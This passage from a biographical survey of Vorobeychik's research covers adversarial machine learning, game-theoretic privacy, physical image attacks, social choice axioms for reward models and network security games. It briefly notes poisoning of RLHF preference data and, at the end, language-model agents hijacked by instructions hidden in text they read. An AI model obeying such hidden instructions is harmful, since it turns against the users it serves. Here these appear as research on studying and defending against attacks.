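The choice of features to fix matters a good deal. When the team fixed only those related to JavaScript, as a human expert might, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with the full set, but Hidost fell to 53%, worse than with none fixed.

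Retraining on EvadeML itself gives the best result for SL2013 in the table, but those detectors were trained against only that attack. Against another program, MalGAN, which outputs lists of features rather than working files, their robustness was 0% in most cases, while the detectors trained with conserved features scored 100%. The team also wrote an attack that disguised the tags that PDFRate's conserved features depend on. A detector that used only those features stopped none of these files, but the one retrained on simulated attacks stopped 98%. Tong and colleagues found this surprising and did not fully explain it.

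This work covers only one file format, and its definition of a conserved feature applies only to yes-or-no features. At Washington University, Vorobeychik's group later studied a similar problem, in which an attacker targets an image classifier by altering a physical object instead of a digital picture.

### When re-identification pays

Researchers who share medical data usually remove names first, but a recipient may still be able to re-identify a record by linking it to the person it describes. At Vanderbilt, Vorobeychik worked with a group that studied whether anyone would benefit enough from re-identification to attempt it, whereas most earlier studies had examined whether it was possible. The group included Bradley Malin, who works on biomedical informatics, and Ellen Wright Clayton, who is trained in medicine and law. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at the University of Texas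 at Dallas, was another regular collaborator.

Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2015), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, modeled data sharing as a Stackelberg game. The publisher moves first and chooses how much detail g to release about each person, for example an exact age or a ten-year range. The recipient then decides whether to attack. The payoffs for each record are:

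| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | v(g) | v(g) − Lπ(g) |
| Recipient | 0 | Lπ(g) − c |

Here v(g) is the value of sharing the record at that level of detail, π(g) is the chance that an attack succeeds, c is the cost of an attack, and L is both the publisher's loss and the recipient's gain if the attack succeeds. The recipient attacks only if Lπ(g) is greater than c.

The team set L at $300, close to the average fine per record for breaches of US health-privacy rules, and c at $4, the price of a basic report from an online data broker. They valued a fully detailed record at $1,200, based on the grant funding for one genomics project. If n people match the released details, the chance of picking the right one is 1/n. An attack is therefore profitable only when fewer than 75 people match.

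One of their examples is a 48-year-old Asian woman in a small Tennessee ZIP code. Under Safe Harbor, a widely used federal standard for removing identifying details, the publisher hides the last two digits of her ZIP code and releases the rest. An attacker then has a one-in-seven chance of success and expects to gain about $39. The game's solution keeps her full ZIP code and age but hides her race and gender. The attacker's chance drops to about 1%, so an attack no longer pays, and the publisher's payoff rises from $776 to $1,050.

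The full study used 32,561 census records, to which the team had added Tennessee ZIP codes:

| Policy | Publisher's average payoff per record | Records worth attacking | Expected re-identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | $852 | 2.7% | 58 |
| Best for the publisher | $1,196 | 21.9% | 359 |
| Best with no attack worthwhile | $1,170 | 0% | 0 |
| Best that also meets Safe Harbor | $853 | 0.9% | 9 |

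The policy that is best for the publisher leads to six times as many re-identifications as Safe Harbor, because the publisher's payoff counts harm to a patient only through the assumed fine. The third row is the more useful result, because making every attack unprofitable lowers the publisher's payoff by only about 2% and still lets the publisher share far more detail than Safe Harbor allows.

Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to genetic summary data in *Expanding Access to Large-Scale Genomic Data While Promoting Privacy*. These data include tables showing how common each genetic variant is among a study's participants. Someone who already has a named person's genome can use a table to test whether the genome matches the study group more closely than the general population, and so infer whether the person took part. After researchers demonstrated this in 2008, the US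 National Institutes of Health stopped sharing such tables openly.

The data came from SPHINX, a public resource with summaries for 8,194 people. The publisher could withhold some variants and require a data use agreement with penalties for attempted re-identification. *A Game Theoretic Model for Privacy-Preserving Genomic Data Sharing*, a later poster (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2021), lists assumed values of $360 gained for each person detected, an expected penalty of $180, and a cost of $60 per record. If the attacker bears both the penalty and the cost on every attempt, an attempt is profitable only when its chance of success is above two-thirds.

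The game's policy gave the publisher the highest payoff. It did far better than a conventional policy of withholding variants but only slightly better than a data use agreement alone, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Investigators apply game theory to study of genomic privacy* (2017). Most of the benefit in this case seems to come from the threat of a penalty. A version that made all attacks unprofitable still beat the best existing method of withholding variants.

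These answers depend on assumed costs and motives. Nobody had ever paid a fine for re-identifying data, so in the 2015 study Wan and colleagues used fines for data breaches, which ranged from $1.80 to $1,689 per record in the recent cases they list. When they varied the dollar values widely, the games mostly kept their advantage over Safe Harbor. In the 2017 study, too, the game's policy generally remained the best.

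Changing the dollar values does not account for attackers with other motives, though. The model's attacker wants money, but Vanderbilt University Medical Center notes that the people known to have re-identified health data were mostly academics who wanted to show that they could. Someone like that may attack even at a loss. The 2015 paper also acknowledges that its "zero" risk is an underestimate because a thief might steal the data from an honest recipient. The 2021 poster still lists irrational attackers as future work.

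The group did relax the assumption that the attacker has only one outside source of data. In *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* (2021), Wan and others let the attacker combine several sources in stages, and found that publishers could still share most data at low risk. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* (2025), a review by Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues, concludes that the risk of re-identification is real, though people often overstate it. Clayton and Malin are among the review's authors, so it partly assesses their own work.

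Li, Vorobeychik, Malin and another colleague also used machine learning to remove names and other sensitive details from free text. In their method, the publisher of the data trains a classifier to find such details, withholds whatever it flags, and trains another classifier on what remains. The publisher repeats this until an attacker with limited resources would gain little by searching the remaining text. In tests on several collections of text, this took at most five rounds and left more than 93% of the data available to share.

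### Other applications and recognition

At Vanderbilt, Vorobeychik also studied the spread of rooftop solar panels with Haifeng Zhang, Letchford and Kiran Lakkaraju. They used a data-driven agent-based model, which simulates many individual decision makers. Other papers applied Stackelberg games to vaccine design, while others used predictions of future incidents to allocate emergency responders.

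Vorobeychik also returned to the security games of his Sandia years, to study what happens when several agencies defend different targets independently. In 2015, he and Jian Lou found that the agencies often overprotect their targets, sometimes by a lot. Extra protection at one agency's sites can send the attacker to another's, which gives each agency a reason to outspend its neighbors.

A paper by Zhang, Ariel Procaccia and Vorobeychik on spreading influence through a network was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2015 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. In 2016 Vorobeychik gave a spotlight talk, "Adversarial AI", at IJCAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence.

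The National Science Foundation then awarded Vorobeychik a five-year, $518,000 CAREER grant for the project "Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Social Good", which began in March 2017. In the Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *Vorobeychik receives NSF career development award*, he said that methods developed for games such as chess and poker did not suit many real situations. The aim was "a general framework for adversarial AI that is far broader in scope". The proposal extended the earlier work on blocking attack plans to many other kinds of attack, and listed data sharing, audits and vaccine design as applications. The grant also helped pay for the conserved-features study.

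In 2018 Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu published a book, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on attacks against learning systems and the defenses against them.

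## Washington University: physical attacks, genetic privacy and learning from human preferences (2018–2026)

Vorobeychik moved to Washington University in St. Louis in 2018. University news articles from 2020, 2021 and 2023 call him an associate professor, while his personal website lists him as a professor. His faculty profile gives no rank.

In 2020 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded a two-year, $500,000 planning grant to a team preparing a proposal for a national AI research institute. Bruno Sinopoli, an engineer at the university, led the team, and Vorobeychik was one of four co-investigators. According to WashU's *McKelvey Engineering gets NSF AI Institute planning grant*, the theme was trustworthy autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles and delivery drones. The wider team included William Yeoh and Ning Zhang, Washington University computer scientists who often write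 papers with Vorobeychik.

By 2023 Vorobeychik had also won a $400,000 NSF grant to develop algorithms that approximate equilibria in large games with incomplete information. In *Artificial intelligence takes on complex strategic interactions*, Ballard quotes him explaining that when actors have different goals, "what each agent should do is not obvious", because it depends on what everyone else does. He planned to have neural networks find the parts of a game that matter, so the algorithms could handle much larger games.

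### Stickers and eyeglasses

Most research on fooling image classifiers assumes that the attacker can change every pixel slightly. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign is more likely to put stickers on it, which changes a few pixels a lot. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested whether the standard defenses also work against attacks like this. The three researchers presented the paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020.

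One standard defense is adversarial training, which relies on simulated attacks, like the retraining in the PDF malware study. It looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, ε limits how much any pixel can change, and L measures the model's error. Another defense, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

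Neither adversarial training nor smoothing worked well. The team attacked a face-recognition model with patterned eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the image. The unprotected model identified ten people with 98.9% accuracy without an attack. The most robust adversarially trained model scored under 40% against strong attacks and under 70% without an attack. Smoothing scored below 20%, often close to zero. On 40 images of stop signs with adversarial stickers, the best adversarially trained model scored under 50% against strong attacks, and smoothing scored slightly above 60%.

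These defenses did resist the attacks they were designed for. One adversarially trained face model kept 84% accuracy under small pixel changes that reduced the unprotected model to 2%. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that the defenses were designed for the wrong attack.

They kept adversarial training but replaced the many small changes with a single rectangle, which the simulated attacker could place anywhere and fill with any pattern. Finding the best pattern for every position would be slow, so they slid a plain gray rectangle across the image, found where it did the most harm, and optimized the pattern only at that position. A faster version tried only a few promising positions.

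With this training, accuracy on the attacked stop signs rose to over 90%, or about 85% with the faster version. The model still recognized every unaltered stop sign, and its accuracy on traffic signs in general fell only from about 99% to 95%. The face model also became much more robust to the eyeglasses, even though eyeglass frames are not rectangular. It was robust to adversarial patches covering up to 20% of the image.

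The tests were small, and all the attacks were digital simulations. Wu and colleagues argue that using simulations makes their results conservative, because a real sticker also has to work after printing and from different viewing angles. They had no method for proving that a model would resist every possible rectangle.

### Matching faces to genomes

After moving to Washington University, Vorobeychik continued his health-data research with Bradley Malin of Vanderbilt. In 2017 the company Human Longevity and other groups had reported that they could predict a person's facial appearance from DNA, which raised the possibility of identifying the owner of an anonymous genome from a photograph. Rajagopal Venkatesaramani, a graduate student at Washington University, Malin and Vorobeychik tested this in *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* (2021), using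 photographs that people had posted online.

The team found public photographs of 126 people who had shared their genomes on OpenSNP, an open website. Neural networks predicted each person's sex, hair color, eye color and skin color from the photograph. The team then scored each genome j as a match for photograph i:

score(i, j) = Σ log P(zᵢₚ | yⱼ),

where zᵢₚ is the predicted value of trait p, yⱼ is the genome, and the sum covers the four traits. The genome with the highest score is the best guess.

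The best guess was right up to 25% of the time when there were about ten genomes to choose from, and almost never when there were more than 100. Even knowing the person's true traits did not help much. The right genome was among the top five guesses nearly 80% of the time for the smallest groups and just under 20% of the time for groups of more than 100. Five genomes picked at random would include the right one 50% of the time in a group of ten and 5% of the time in a group of 100.

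The risk was lower than earlier work had implied, for several reasons. Earlier studies used three-dimensional face scans or photographs taken under controlled lighting, whereas online photographs vary in quality and may show people with dyed hair or tinted contact lenses. Eye color mattered a lot for matching but was especially hard to predict. The method also sorts people into only 54 combinations of traits, so many people in a large database share the same combination. The real risk is probably lower still, because the study assumed that the attacker knew the person's genome was in the database.

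These are averages, though, and Vorobeychik cautioned in a WashU article that "it is possible that for some people the privacy risk is indeed high".

For those people, the team designed a filter that alters a photograph before its owner posts it. The filter uses the same mathematics as an evasion attack, but to lower the attacker's matching score for the correct genome. An almost invisible change of at most 0.01 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to bring successful matches close to zero, worse than random guessing.

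An attacker could respond by training the networks on altered photographs. When the team tried this, the attacker's success rate against the same filter rose to about 20% in the most favorable case. Raising the limit to 0.025 brought the rate back to nearly zero but made the changes visible. Venkatesaramani and colleagues acknowledge that better photographs or better prediction of eye color could raise the risk, though they expect it to remain limited.

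### Reward models as elections

Vorobeychik's recent work includes AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses from a language model. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

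The usual way to fit a reward model r is to minimize

Σ ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

summed over every comparison in which someone preferred response a to response b. This is the Bradley–Terry model. It suits people who are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that people may instead disagree because they have different values. In that case, training a reward model is more like holding an election, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, can help to judge the result. Luise Ge and Junlin Wu of Washington University worked on the paper with Ariel Procaccia, by then at Harvard, and others. Vorobeychik's CAREER grant helped to fund it, as it had the two studies above.

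In their model, a list of numerical features describes each response, and a reward is a weighted sum of those features. Each voter has private weights, and the reward model must settle on one set of weights for everybody. The paper tests training methods against two social choice axioms, which are conditions that a sensible voting rule should meet:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers a to b, then a gets the higher reward.
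- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, then the rule outputs that ranking.

Suppose three voters compare four responses, described by their length and accuracy relative to response D. Two voters score a response by its accuracy plus its length, while the third, who dislikes length, scores it by accuracy minus length. The last column shows the rewards after standard training on all the comparisons.

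| Response | Length | Accuracy | Score for two voters | Score for third voter | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.006 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every voter prefers C to D, but D gets the higher reward, which violates Pareto optimality. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a weight of 1 on each feature would produce the majority's ranking (A, B, C, D).

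Training gave length a weight of about 0.50 and accuracy about −0.62, even though all the voters like accuracy. The comparisons record which response each voter prefers but not how strongly. A two-to-one vote pulls the difference between two rewards toward ln 2, or about 0.69, because at that difference the model predicts a two-to-one vote. If only length counted, A's reward would have to be three times B's, which is too large a difference to fit the votes. The only way to lower A's reward without lowering B's is to penalize accuracy. The unanimous vote for C over D does little to prevent this, because the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

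Ge and colleagues used an example with six responses to prove that this problem affects a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on the majority's choice for each pair, rather than individual votes, restores pairwise majority consistency. However, they also proved that no rule based only on majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards must be linear.

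Their alternative adapts Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by how many others it beats in head-to-head majority votes. The adapted rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can place there, without reversing a unanimous preference. In the example, A beats three others, B two, C one and D none, so the rule ranks them A, B, C, D.

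The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a response first if most voters do, and a winning response stays first if a voter moves it up. Computing the ranking requires solving small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses. The guarantees assume that weighted sums of the features can represent every voter's ranking. The paper is theoretical, and Ge and colleagues say they were not trying to outperform existing training methods.

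### Replies and extensions

Real reward models are neural networks, which are far more flexible than weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if its parameters are suitably bounded. For polynomials, though, their counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, so it does not show that a very flexible model would fail on a particular dataset.

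They also found a remedy that keeps standard training. If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the two responses in each pair are equally far apart, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions. The example above is far from meeting these conditions because its responses differ much more in length than in accuracy. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when the data meet both conditions.

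Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that a large group of human annotators will rarely be unanimous, which limits how often Pareto optimality matters in ordinary human feedback. They think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A response that is better on every principle should then get a higher reward.

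In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) let each response's reward depart from the weighted sum and found the smallest total departure that satisfies both axioms. These adjustments do not carry over to new responses, so the team also developed a way to choose weights that violate fewer of the voters' unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset of real preferences, this method reduced violations by 16% compared with standard training. The team also noted a wrong parameter value in the 2024 proof, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.

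Other researchers changed the loss function. In 2025 Xiao and colleagues weighted the Bradley–Terry loss by majority preferences. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, this satisfies both axioms, but only when rewards are not restricted to linear functions. The same year, Procaccia and others found a weighting that stops near-duplicate responses from distorting the result.

A dataset may contain only one comparison per annotator. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that one comparison each, from enough people, is enough to estimate the population's average weights and so find the response with the highest average utility. However, one comparison per person is not enough to determine how much people disagree.

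For example, suppose that half the users of a chatbot want long answers and half want short ones. In another population, half want formal answers and half want informal ones. If each person chooses between a long, formal answer and a short, informal one, both populations split evenly. If each person also chooses between a long, informal answer and a short, formal one, everyone in the first population picks the long answer both times or the short answer both times, while everyone in the second picks one long answer and one short one.

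The paper proves that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. One comparison is enough if people respond only when their preference is strong. A developer could then choose a response by its average utility minus a penalty for how widely utility varies, or choose a set of responses such that most people like at least one. The results assume that developers can create pairs of responses that differ in any direction they choose, which is hard with real text.

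Attackers can also target preference data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *RLHFPoison* that reversing selected comparisons can change how the trained language model behaves.

### Protecting language models and testing their choices

Language models can also be copied through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which may belong to another company. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Xinhang Ma, Yeoh, Zhang and Vorobeychik studied how the teacher's owner could prevent unauthorized copying by rewriting the reasoning that the teacher shows to users. One approach instructs a language model to rewrite the reasoning, and the other uses gradients to search directly for changes that make the student worse.

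The simple instructions made the reasoning much less useful for training a student, while the teacher's own performance stayed the same or improved. Rewriting could also plant a watermark that later showed up in the student, and the team detected it reliably with almost no false alarms, according to the paper's abstract. The paper appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Yeoh, Zhang and Vorobeychik had earlier worked together on attacks against internet voice calls, and the bibliography site DBLP lists papers by Yeoh and Vorobeychik on fairness in ridesharing.

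At the same ACL meeting, Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Vorobeychik presented a comparison of how 20 language models and a group of people choose between risky options. Models trained to reason came close to maximizing their expected payoff, and their choices changed little when the question described losses instead of gains. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people, and their answers changed with the wording and order of the options. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference.

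### Larger simulated networks

In two other papers from 2026, Vorobeychik returned to simulation-based games, the subject of his doctorate. Both use CyGym, a simulator of computer networks under attack that he built with Michael Lanier. To solve such a game, the analyst starts with a few strategies for the attacker and defender, finds the equilibrium among them, trains a new best response for each side, and repeats. This becomes very slow on large networks because each new strategy has to account for actions on every device.

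Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, added a small neural network that picks the devices most worth acting on at each step. The number of devices it picks grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so it picks four in a network of 10,000. Their method, MetaDOAR, had the highest average payoff of the seven methods compared at every size from 10 to 10,000 devices. With 1,000 devices, its payoff was 0.14 per device, twice that of the next-best methods.

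The evidence is thin because each result comes from only two runs. With ten devices, the gap between MetaDOAR and the runner-up was much smaller than the margin of error. The comparison also uses the players' payoffs instead of their regret, so it does not directly measure how close each method came to an equilibrium.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, measured regret directly. They wanted to reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate the payoffs for each pair of strategies. An existing theorem says that regret in the true game is at most twice the largest error in any estimated payoff. They proved a tighter limit for the defender,

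regret ≤ 2 · maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ|eᵢⱼ|,

where qⱼ is the probability that the attacker plays strategy j at the estimated equilibrium, and eᵢⱼ is the error in the defender's payoff when strategy i meets strategy j. The attacker has a matching limit.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the attacker plays three strategies with probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%. If the errors for these strategies are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 whatever the defender does, the old limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The new limit is 0.028, because it ignores the error of 0.5 for the strategy the attacker never plays.

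Their method therefore simulates pairs of strategies that the equilibrium is likely to use and whose payoffs are uncertain. A model trained on all earlier simulations predicts the payoffs of the other pairs. The method also simulates some pairs at random, in case the model is wrong about which ones matter. On three artificial games, the new limits were four to six times tighter than the old one, and the method found equilibria with lower regret than three rival methods given the same number of simulations.

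One of those rivals, a search that always explores the profile with the lowest estimated regret, did better when the set of strategies was fixed and simulations were scarce. Lanier and colleagues attribute their method's advantage elsewhere to learning from earlier rounds, which is not possible with a fixed set. They also tested the method on CyGym and on a new game in which the machines on the network are language-model agents that an attacker can take over by hiding instructions in the text they read. In both, the method had the lowest regret when simulations were scarcest.
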